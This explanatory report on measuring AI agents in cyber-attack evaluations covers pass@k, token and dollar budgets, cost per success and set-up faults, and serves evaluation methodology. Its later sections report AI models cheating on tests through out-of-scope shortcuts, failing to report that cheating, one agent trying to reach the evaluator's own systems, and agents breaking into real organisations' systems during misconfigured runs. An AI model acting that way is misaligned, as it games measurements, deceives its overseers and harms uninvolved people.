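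Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports more mixed results. The model succeeded in every run of the company's network attack simulations, compared with 94% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did not succeed against fully hardened targets. This doesn't contradict AISI's result, because "hardened" may mean different things in the two sets of tests. On tasks that test whether an agent can avoid detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. These scores suggest that the gap between the two models on Zero Energy would have been smaller if someone had been defending the network.

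## How large should a budget be, and should it go to one run or several?

An evaluator with a budget of 50 million tokens per task can give them all to one run or divide them among ten. One long run shows how far an agent gets if it keeps going, while ten shorter runs show how often it succeeds from a fresh start. The same model can score very differently under the two approaches, even with the same total budget.

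### The chance that at least one run succeeds

To calculate pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent runs succeeds, Wei and colleagues use a standard formula that needs the number of runs *n* and the number of successes *c*:

```
pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures.

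Suppose 3 of 12 runs succeed. Pass@1 is 3/12, or 25%. For pass@4, there are 495 ways to choose four of the 12 runs, and 126 of those groups contain only failures. That is about 25% of the groups, so pass@4 is about 75%.

The shortcut 1 − 0.75⁴, which treats the observed 25% as the agent's true success rate, gives 68%. On average, this method underestimates pass@*k*. The standard formula is also unreliable when *k* is close to *n*. Any ten of these 12 runs must include a success, so the formula estimates pass@10 at 100%, yet an agent with a true success rate of 25% would fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time.

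For a benchmark, evaluators calculate pass@*k* for each task and average the results. Two agents with a pass@1 of 50% can differ widely at pass@4. An agent with an even chance on every task has a pass@4 of 94%, while one that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest stays at 50%. A large rise from pass@1 to pass@*k* is a sign that many failures were due to chance.

Pass@*k* also assumes that somebody can tell which run succeeded. In a CTF, the flag shows this without extra work, but ten runs of a penetration test produce ten sets of findings that somebody has to validate.

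### Starting again or carrying on

Let *F*(*t*) be the probability that a run has solved a task by the time it has used *t* tokens. With a total budget *B*, one run succeeds with probability *F*(*B*), and at least one of *k* equal runs succeeds with probability

```
1 − [1 − F(B/k)]^k
```

The table applies this to two invented tasks with a budget of 50 million tokens. On the puzzle, a run succeeds 20% of the time within 5 million tokens, 30% within 10 million and 60% within 50 million. On the network, where the agent must work through several machines in order, the figures are 0%, 2% and 60%.

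| Task | One run of 50 million | Five runs of 10 million | Ten runs of 5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle | 60% | 83% | 89% |
| Network | 60% | 10% | 0% |

Dividing a budget among several runs would make no difference if an unfinished run had the same chance of success in every further million tokens. Restarts help when that chance falls during a run, perhaps because the agent has settled on a wrong idea or keeps repeating itself. One long run is better when the chance rises because each completed step makes the next one possible. The Last Ones is an extreme example of a task that favors a long run. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so ten runs of 10 million would have produced no complete attack.

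Short runs also use fewer tokens per turn, because the scaffold resends less history, so dividing a token budget among several short runs allows more turns in total. With the values used earlier to illustrate resending, one run of 30 turns uses as many tokens as 3.6 runs of 15 turns.

Each run can also build on the one before it. Wei and colleagues had the model read its latest failed run and write notes to add to the next run's opening prompt. On 36 InterCode-CTF tasks, this solved more tasks than the same number of independent runs. With eight hours on an H100 graphics processor, which cost under $36, the success rate rose by more than 40% from a baseline of 58%. That baseline was the average for a single run, so part of the rise comes from repetition alone. The comparison with independent runs is better evidence that the notes helped, and it means an ordinary pass@*k* can understate what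 a persistent attacker would achieve.

### Targets that remember

Repetition works this way only if every run faces the same target, so Wei and colleagues allow only one run when the attacker can't reset or duplicate the environment.

Pass@*k* measured on fresh copies of a server can be badly wrong for repeated attempts against the same server. Suppose an agent succeeds on 25% of first attempts, and the server shuts it out after any failure. Four attempts against that server still succeed only 25% of the time, but 12 runs on fresh copies might give a pass@4 of 75%. If each failure instead halved the next attempt's chance of success, four attempts would succeed about 40% of the time. Pass@*k* can also be too low, because a failed attempt may leave something useful behind, such as an open session.

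A longer run doesn't help an agent that locks the account it needs in turn 5, because the account stays locked for the remaining turns. Wei and colleagues expect attackers who get only one real attempt to improve their agent on practice material first, so pass@1 for an unprepared agent may underestimate their chance of success.

Most security benchmarks run in containers or simulated networks that the evaluator can restore, so the evaluator can always compute pass@*k*, even for a range that represents a company's live network. The result measures the success of an attacker who could restore the network too. It may be informative about criminals who try many similar targets and need only occasional success, a case that Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* discusses. It is much less informative about an attack on one well-defended organisation, where a failed attempt can alert the defenders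 and permanently close the route.

### One long run against ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues compared the two ways of dividing a budget, but only on the five benchmarks outside security. They left out the CTF tasks and The Last Ones because AISI had collected that data separately. For each total budget, they divided the tokens equally among one, two, five or ten of their existing runs and calculated pass@*k*. The table gives averages over six models at each benchmark's full budget.

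| Benchmark | Total budget (tokens) | One run | Ten runs | Gain in points | Budget at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | 28.3 | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | 18.9 | about 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 6.3 | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 2.8 | 23–30 million |
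| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 2.8 | 9–10 million |

Ten runs did better than one on every benchmark, but by much less on the last three, where agents use tools in an environment that persists between turns. On these three, which most resemble security tasks, splitting the budget helped only when it was near the top of the range.

The large gains on the first two should be discounted, because the several runs together probably used more tokens than the single run, even though the budgets were equal. Nearly all HealthBench runs stopped when the agent kept repeating an answer, long before their tokens ran out, and many runs on Humanity's Last Exam also stopped early. A run that stops after 500,000 tokens uses the same number under a cap of 1 million as under 10 million, so ten such runs use ten times as many tokens as one.

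HealthBench has a further problem, since a model grades its answers and the grades are noisy. Pass@10 counts a task as solved if any of ten runs passes, so one generous grade can make a failed task count as solved. McFadyen and colleagues argue that errors in both directions cancel out, which is true of an average but not of pass@10.

Newer models gained less from restarts on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did worse with ten runs than with one, as did Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench. Six models are too few to establish a firm trend, and the FrontierMath set is small, but the result is consistent with the gains recent models make in very long runs. AISI could check whether it holds for security tasks, because it has five runs of up to 50 million tokens for each model on each CTF task.

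### Cost per success

A success rate doesn't show how much each run costs. Irregular proposes also reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful runs. If an agent succeeds in 1% of runs and each run costs $1, a success costs $100 on average, which many attackers could afford.

Irregular reports that a leading model of late 2025 succeeded on a cryptography challenge in 1.7% of runs, at an average of $3.81 per run, or $224 per success. On a network challenge, the model succeeded in 4.16% of runs, at $40.18 per run, or $965 per success. Irregular concludes that a task should count as practically solved if its cost per success is manageable.

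The dollar figures are uncertain. Irregular doesn't state the number of runs, but a success rate of 4.16% is about what one success in 24 runs would give. If so, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 21%, and the cost per success from about $190 to $38,000.

When no run succeeds, the cost per success can't be calculated, but the total spent suggests a minimum. After *n* failures in a row, a common statistical rule puts the success rate below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so the cost per success is probably more than a third of the total spent. Irregular contrasts a task unsolved after $10,000 in tokens with one that the evaluator abandoned after $2. The cost per success is probably above about $3,300 for the first task and 67 cents for the second.

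Raising the cap on each run affects this measure in two ways, by giving slow runs time to succeed and by letting failing runs spend more. Suppose an evaluator runs an agent ten times on one task. Four runs would succeed, after spending $2, $3, $4 and $15, and the other six would never succeed.

| Cap per run | Successes | Total spending | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0 | $10 | – |
| $2 | 1 | $20 | $20.00 |
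| $3 | 2 | $29 | $14.50 |
| $4 | 3 | $37 | $12.33 |
| $10 | 3 | $79 | $26.33 |
| $15 | 4 | $114 | $28.50 |
| $20 | 4 | $144 | $36.00 |

With a cap of $4, the three successful runs cost $9 and the seven others cost $28, for a total of $37. This cap gives the lowest cost per success, so an attacker who could reset the target would do best to stop each run at $4 and start again.

The success rate is 30% at the $4 cap and peaks at 40%, which it reaches only at the $15 cap. Raising the cap from $4 to $15 costs another $77 and produces one more success. That $77 is over six times the average cost per success at the $4 cap. This is poor value for someone who wants cheap successes, but an evaluator who wants to know what the agent can do may find it worthwhile.

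AISI and Irregular found the same fall and rise on subsets of their difficult tasks. One would expect the rise if most of the remaining runs were stuck. *CyberGym* (2025), a benchmark built on real-world security problems, describes agents that solved the simpler cases early and then spent many steps on harder ones without success.

AISI suggests that setting the cap at the lowest point can maximise the estimate of capability without overspending. This does avoid overspending, but it maximises the estimate only if few successes require a higher cap. Some of AISI's tasks were solved only with budgets above 10 million tokens. Across a whole benchmark, the many easy tasks can put the lowest point at a cap too low for the hardest tasks to be solved.

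### Dollar caps on attack and defence tasks

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) applied cost caps to attack and defence tasks, using the same basic scaffold for both. The attack tasks were 39 Cybench challenges, each run three times. The defence tasks were the 31 scored questions in BOTS v1, a public exercise from the software company Splunk in which an analyst searches a fictional company's security logs to reconstruct two attacks. Some questions depend on earlier ones. Agents could also pay for outside information, such as the registration history of a web address, and those fees counted towards the cost.

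Most runs had a cap of $2.10. The researchers then recalculated the scores as if the cap had been $0.80:

| Model | Cybench, $0.80 | Cybench, full run | BOTS v1, $0.80 | BOTS v1, full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 74.1% | 81.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 43.9% | 43.9% | 73.8% | 77.8% |

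On Cybench, the extra money raised Opus 4.8's score by almost 19 points and DeepSeek v4 Flash's by 10, but GPT-5.5's by under 3, because it had already solved most of its tasks cheaply. GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.8 was therefore 36 points under the lower cap and 20 in the full runs. Success also rose with total tokens.

A cap on tool calls would have had a different effect. Most models levelled off within about 50 calls on Cybench, while DeepSeek v4 Flash was still solving tasks after 800. It averaged 145 calls per run, compared with 21 for GPT-5.5, but its runs cost about 42 cents each, compared with 36 cents. A limit of 50 calls would penalise DeepSeek v4 Flash heavily even though its calls cost very little.

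For the same model, cost per success rose along with the success rate. Kassianik and colleagues report $1.03 per solved task at the lower cap and $1.45 at the higher one. These figures divide the cost of all three rounds of runs by the number of tasks solved in an average round. The totals must cover all three rounds, because if Opus 4.8's $94.58 covered a single round of 39 runs, the average cost per run would exceed the cap. Dividing by the number of successful runs, as Irregular does, gives about $0.34 and $0.48. The higher cap produced about 12 more successful runs for an additional $18.45, or roughly $1.54 each.

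GPT-5.6 Sol was the cheapest model on Cybench by either calculation. It refused the task in 106 of its 117 runs, at almost no cost, and solved the other 11, so a low cost per success means little without the success rate.

On BOTS v1, agents that made more tool calls did not reliably score higher. Opus 4.8 earned the most points with about six tool calls per question, while DeepSeek v4 Flash made about 48 and scored 21 points lower. Kassianik and colleagues conclude that defensive work depends more on disciplined searching than on budget. Extra calls often came after the agent had missed the important evidence.

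The contrast in their table is weaker than this suggests. GPT-5.5 gained more from the extra money on BOTS v1 than on Cybench, and Opus 4.8 had less than 9 points left to gain. The scoring also puts long runs at a disadvantage, because each wrong answer reveals a hint that reduces the points for a later correct answer.

Memorization may also explain part of the pattern. BOTS v1 has been public for years, and GPT-5.5 got 55% of the points and Opus 4.8 got 50% without any tools or case notes. A larger budget can't improve an answer the model has already memorized. The effect varies widely between models, as Claude Fable 5 scored only 15% this way. The researchers didn't report this check for either DeepSeek model.

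DeepSeek v4 Flash was run on BOTS v1 a second time with the cap raised to $4.20. Its score moved from 73.0% to 73.9%, a difference well within chance. Total spending fell from $43.50 to $39.29, which is less than 50 cents per question under either cap, so the agent used very little of the extra allowance. A separate limit of 250 messages stopped 8 of 93 runs at the lower cap and 14 at the higher one. The test shows that the dollar cap wasn't limiting this agent, but not how it would have performed with more messages.

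### What rescoring assumes

The $0.80 columns come from finished runs. The log records spending after each model call, and the researchers counted a run as failed once its total passed $0.80. To get the cost per success at the lower cap, an evaluator also has to count each run's spending only up to $0.80.

Rescoring needs no new runs, and it compares each run with itself, so chance differences between sets of runs can't be mistaken for an effect of the cap. However, it can only show the effect of caps lower than the one the runs had. DeepSeek v4 Pro shows no gain on Cybench because its runs were capped at $0.75, and how they would have done with a higher cap is unknown.

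The main weakness of reading a budget curve from single runs is that an agent told of a smaller cap might have acted differently. With $0.80 to spend, it might try the most promising approach first, skip a slow scan or submit a doubtful flag before the money runs out. In a review of ways to measure agents, METR (2026) points out that such a curve matches separate runs at each budget only if the agent's behaviour depends on the past and not on what it expects. METR thinks agents should ideally know their budget, but is unsure how large the effect is.

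Kassianik and colleagues' agents were not told their cost or token budgets, so rescoring gives a fair estimate for them. An agent that is told its budget may do better, as Liu and colleagues found when they tested a web-search agent under a tight limit. Rescored results are therefore more likely to understate than overstate what such an agent could do with little money, though Lin and colleagues' work on budget prediction suggests that some strong models would use this information poorly.

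The same caution applies to McFadyen and colleagues' comparison. Their "short" runs were long runs with a cut-off, and the agents had no reason to hurry.

### The ceiling and the cheap attempt

Evaluators who want to know the most a model could do for a well-funded attacker need high caps. Wei and colleagues recommend increasing both the number of runs and the turns in each until the score stops rising, and showing that it has stopped. On AISI's CTF tasks, scores were still rising at 50 million tokens for every model tested, so evaluators still have to choose a limit. Irregular would base it on how much money the relevant attackers have, with a margin in case they have better agents than the evaluator.

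Low caps save money. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that one leaderboard of agent tests spent $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or $1.84 each. The same number of runs would cost about $217,000 at $10 each, the average for AISI's long runs. A budget that many groups can afford also lets them compare results. A low cap can also separate strong models, because scores bunch together near 100% when every model has ample time. METR cites an AISI post in which success rates without the 2.5-million-token cap were too high to calculate time horizons.

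McFadyen and colleagues note that scores under a low cap, at the cheap end of the curve, also show what attackers with few resources could do. A model that solves a task for 50 cents puts that task within reach of far more people than one that needs $50, even if both eventually reach the same score.

A larger budget doesn't always produce many more successes. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026), a benchmark of flaws in the business logic of real software, limits each attempt to $5 and 20 minutes, so its 1,584 attempts could cost up to $7,920 and take up to 528 hours of agent time. In a follow-up with higher limits, agents made 139 attempts at ten tasks. They succeeded eight times, on three of the tasks, and five of those successes finished within the original limits. The paper describes the other seven tasks as remaining unsolved, which suggests that agents had not solved any of the ten before.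 If so, five of the successes needed only another attempt, and three needed the larger budget.

An evaluator can avoid choosing between one long run and several short ones by doing a few long runs per task and logging spending at every call. This gives the score at the high cap, an estimate of the score at every lower cap, and pass@*k* from the repeats. The estimates are weaker for small budgets. A few extra runs under a low cap, with agents that know about the cap, would test those estimates for a small fraction of the cost of the long runs.

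## When does a score reflect the set-up instead of the model?

An agent may fail a task because a file was missing or because it refused to start, and it may capture the flag because somebody left the answer where it could find it. A success curve that includes such runs can understate or overstate the agent's skill. Extra runs don't correct the error if the same fault affects all of them.

| Fault | Error in the score | Sign in the log |
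|---|---|---|
| Broken tool, missing file, wrong instruction | too low | the same error message in many runs |
| Refusal | too low | apologies, few commands |
| Lost session | too low | files that seem to vanish after a timeout |
| Run stopped while still progressing | too low | new findings just before the cap |
| Access the designer did not intend | too high | commands aimed outside the target |
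| Leaked or memorised answer | too high | a correct flag after almost no work |
| Route the task did not mean to allow | too high | a flag without the expected steps |

### What AISI found in 6,390 transcripts

UK AISI ran nine models from two developers ten times each on 71 CTF tasks. The models came out between February 2024 and May 2025, and the newest from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once. The researchers then studied the transcripts to check whether such scores were a fair measure of the models or reflected faults in the set-up.

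They first read failed runs from ten tasks to learn what to look for elsewhere. Across all the transcripts, they counted messages and tool calls and measured how much the models wrote. They also searched for stock refusal phrases. To find subtler behaviour, they had GPT-4.1 check one message at a time for a given statement, such as that the task was impossible. Checking ten failed runs from each model for one statement cost about £30. At that rate, checking all 6,390 transcripts would cost roughly £2,100 per statement, or less, since successful runs tend to be shorter.

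About 30% of the transcripts from one model, which AISI calls B4, were around 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 typically entered these refusals in the `submit` tool, as if they were flags. It called `submit` about 60,000 times in 710 runs.

B4 refused through a tool, so it was the only model from its developer with a near-perfect rate of tool calls. Counting tool calls alone would have missed these refusals.

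Leaving out refused runs raises a model's score. For example, a model that succeeds in 35% of all its runs and never engages with 30% of them succeeds in half of the runs it attempts. The higher score overstates the model's ability if it mostly refuses hard tasks, which it might have failed anyway. AISI says only that B4 might have achieved a much higher pass rate without the refusals.

B5, a newer model from the same developer, refused in 10% of its transcripts, and 31% contained a usage-policy warning. When GPT-4.1 checked B5's messages, it found almost no problems, probably because the checks covered so few tasks. This difference supports AISI's advice to use more than one method.

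Three older models, B1 to B3, tended to drift away from the task instead of refusing it. In unsolved runs, 20–60% of their messages stated that the task was impossible, asked for more information or told the user what to do. Fewer than 75% of their messages included a tool call. AISI thinks different prompts might have raised that rate. If so, the prompt accounts for some of these models' failures.

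Every model could call every tool, and AISI found a negligible number of calls that the scaffold couldn't parse. But a setting can fail without an error message. AISI set reasoning to "high" for models A3 and A4, but both used very few reasoning tokens.

### Faults in the task and runs that end at the cap

The joint exercise had more trouble with its environments. Seah and colleagues searched the InterCode-CTF transcripts for signs of faults such as missing files, unavailable services and timeouts, and found them in 40% of Model F's failed runs and 13% of Model E's. Both models attempted the same tasks, so the difference probably reflects what each model tried to do as well as the state of the environment.

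In one task, the prompt named a file `encrypt.txt` when the actual file was `encrypt.py`. Seah and colleagues blame this for four failures in ten runs. But in the transcript they reproduce, the folder listing showed the correct name, and the agent later gave up because it couldn't factor a number. A better agent would probably have recovered from the error in the prompt.

A language-model scan also flagged failed internet access in nearly all of the roughly 40 hard tasks and in very few easy ones, usually together with missing programs. Tasks counted as hard if their average success rate was below 50%, so cause and effect are difficult to separate. Some tasks may have been hard because the agent couldn't download a program it needed, or agents may attempt more downloads when a task is hard for other reasons. Repeating the runs with the programs already installed would show which explanation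 is right.

A run that ends at its cap may have stalled earlier. Model E hit the token limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench runs, but doubling the limit to 5 million tokens produced almost no more successes. Many of its runs had stalled, and in 28.9% of all its runs it made exactly the same tool call at least three times in a row.

Model F more often stopped by itself. It abandoned about 40% of its failed runs, often by calling a `give_up` tool that the scaffold provided. Wei and colleagues' agent had no such tool. Evaluators comparing the two studies need to know about this difference, because it changes how many tokens a failed run uses and how many chances the agent has to recover.

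### Cheating

Faults that raise a score appear in successful runs, which evaluators have less reason to read. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as an out-of-scope or rule-breaking action that takes an unintended shortcut to the goal. The term doesn't imply that the model meant to deceive anyone.

AISI found that every model it checked tried to cheat without being prompted to, and it found attempts in all its cyber capability evaluations. According to The Decoder, the rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475). AISI saw no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat.

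A language model labelled the runs, and AISI tested it on cheating examples that people had identified. It can still miss cases, so AISI treats the rates as lower bounds. Asking the models that produced the runs works poorly, because they did not consistently report their cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either.

These are rates of attempted cheating, and a failed attempt can lower a score by using up the budget. AISI also reviews the transcripts behind its published capability results by hand and reports that, as far as it knows, undetected cheating has not inflated those results.

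Some cheating may be a sign that the task is broken. AISI misconfigured one evaluation so that it had no solution, and the model kept trying and eventually attempted to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. Any agent that followed the rules would have scored zero on that task.

### Three time horizons for one model

When an evaluator does catch a model cheating, somebody has to decide how to score the run. METR (2026) faced this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its ReAct scaffold. METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon on software tasks in three ways:

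| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The model's behaviour is the same in all three rows. To see why the results differ so much, suppose an agent attempts one long task ten times. It solves the task honestly twice, fails three times and cheats successfully five times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% (two of five) if the evaluator discards the cheating runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Only the last figure is above the 50% threshold that defines the horizon.

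Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, but it may have taken a shortcut simply because there was one. Counting it as success credits the model for exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the work the test was meant to measure. Discarding the runs assumes that the remaining ones are representative. It also left METR with no data for several long tasks that would have been informative, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

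METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest. Changing the token budget made a smaller difference to AISI's horizons, though AISI used different models, tasks and success rates.

METR still concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones, but it relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark results that OpenAI had shared. It also believes that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. If so, a clearer rule in the prompt might have narrowed the gap between the three estimates, making the choice of scoring method matter less.

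### The network behind the shell

A shell can use whatever its machine can reach, so the network is part of the agent's interface even though it doesn't appear in the list of tools. Two agents may both have Bash when only one can install a missing program or read its manual online. The agents in AISI's transcript study could visit websites on an approved list.

Too little access produces failures like those in the joint exercise, while too much may let the agent find a published solution or bypass part of the task. The internal network can also affect the score, as the router error in Zero Energy showed.

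In 2026, misconfigured evaluations connected agents to the open internet, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta broke into real organisations' systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a separate case in which the institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

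AISI used to give agents in its cyber ranges internet access so that they could download tools, but it now requires a reason each time it decides to grant access. It is adding finer network controls to the ranges, along with monitoring that can block an action during a run. It is also checking that each task can be solved by the intended route, because some prompts in the 122 runs misled the agent into treating out-of-scope actions as necessary. Anthropic searched its past transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. Anthropic found the four incidents it already knew about and no others as serious.

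These faults also make scores harder to interpret. Anthropic's models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, which contradicted what they could observe. In AISI's case, one agent left material online that later agents found and used, so the runs were no longer independent of each other, as pass@*k* requires them to be.

### Hours for people, tokens for agents

When a study measures how much AI helps people, other conditions can also affect the results. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) at RAND, a research organisation, describe a randomised trial with 157 novices and technically trained people, half of whom could use AI models. Almost nobody completed the harder challenges, with or without AI, and most of the measured benefits of AI were not statistically significant.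 Half of the people with AI access had a model refuse a request, so refusals may also have lowered their results.

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code with Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. People had been given eight hours, but the agents solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

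This is a large change in less than a year, but it isn't all due to better models. The people in the trial used 2025 models in a chat window and had to carry out the work themselves, while Claude Code used newer models and could run its own commands. Testing the 2025 models in Claude Code would show how much the scaffold contributed. Sperisen and colleagues' practical conclusion holds regardless of the scaffold's contribution, because it concerns what someone without expertise can now do by installing a widely available product.

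Someone also had to help the agents when a process hung, although the researchers describe this oversight as minimal. In an unattended evaluation, a hung process might have ended the run or used up its time. One model used progress that a different model had left on the target, which saved it time and money, so its result does not measure how it would perform from a fresh start.

An evaluator can run ten copies of an agent at once and get ten attempts in an hour, at ten times the token cost of one. A person's cost depends mainly on the hours worked. A comparison between people and agents is therefore easier to interpret if it gives both the time and the money spent, including on failed attempts.

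The choice of people and tasks also matters. RAND's participants were not experts, whereas ARTEMIS competed with professionals. Cybench's human times are those of the fastest team. Agents are not always faster than people. SC Media describes a test in which an agent spent an hour and about 500 tool calls without finding a weakness that a human analyst found and used in about five minutes. The researchers observed that agents tend to keep repeating a method after it fails.

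### Reading one failed run

This invented version of the practice task shows how several small faults can add up to a score of zero. The agent has a persistent shell and eight turns, and each command can run for up to 180 seconds. The scaffold counts every model call as a turn.

| Turn | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `ls` | `readme.txt`, `notes` |
| 2 | `cat readme.txt` | the flag is in `notes/index.txt` |
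| 3 | `cat notes/index.txt` | no such file |
| 4 | `cd notes; ls` | `index.md` and three other names |
| 5 | `less index.md` | timed out |
| 6 | `cat index.md` | no such file |
| 7 | no tool call; the model writes that the file has been deleted and asks for help | a message to continue |
| 8 | `grep -r picoCTF .` | `notes/index.md` and the correct flag |

The run ends at the turn limit with a score of 0. Someone who saw only the score might conclude that the model can't search a folder.

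The error in turn 3 comes from the task, because its author wrote the wrong file name. In turn 5, the model opens a viewer that waits for a key press, which is a poor choice in this shell. After the timeout, the scaffold replaces the shell with a new one in `/task` and doesn't tell the model. As a result, the command in turn 6 looks for the file in `/task`, although it is still in `notes`.

The mistake in turn 7 is the model's. It could have run `pwd` to check its working directory, but it treated the file as missing and wrote a question that no one was there to answer. It recovered in turn 8 with a search that would have found the flag in turn 1.

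An evaluator can weigh these causes by asking which single change would have made the run succeed. If `readme.txt` had contained the right name, the model would have read the flag in turn 3 and submitted it in turn 4. If the observation in turn 5 had included a notice of the restart, the model could have used the full path in turn 6 and submitted the flag in turn 7. The run would also have succeeded with a ninth turn, or with a scoring rule like Cybench's, which accepts a flag in an observation. The run is therefore weak evidence that the model can't do the task, but fair evidence that it doesn't check its assumptions after an error.

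The evaluator should correct the file name and the missing notice, then repeat every model's runs on the task. Repeating only the failed runs would raise the score by giving them a second chance, even if the repairs made no difference. Seah and colleagues suggest considering whether to exclude tasks on which agents repeatedly meet such faults. Excluding a task takes less work, but it changes the benchmark and makes the result harder to compare with earlier ones.

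### What to publish with a score

AISI recommends reporting the results of integrity checks alongside an evaluation's findings. For the failed run above, the necessary facts fit in a short table:

| Fact | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tools | Bash and `submit` |
| Session type | persistent shell; restarts in `/task` after a timeout, without notice |
| Output limit | 3,500 characters per observation, with a notice if the scaffold cuts anything |
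| Network | none outside the container |
| Caps | 8 turns, 180 seconds per command, one submission; none on tokens, total time or money |
| Number of runs | one, in a fresh container |
| Reason for stopping | turn limit, with the correct flag in the last observation |
| Scoring | submitted flags only |
| Faults and cheating | wrong file name in the task, unannounced restart; no refusal or cheating |
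| Human help | none |

For a whole benchmark, an evaluator can count how many runs stopped for each reason. For example, 200 of 355 runs might have found the flag, while 90 reached the token cap, 40 gave up, 15 ended in a refusal and 10 hit a fault in the environment. If one model has most of the refusals, or one task has most of the faults, readers also need the counts broken down by model and task.
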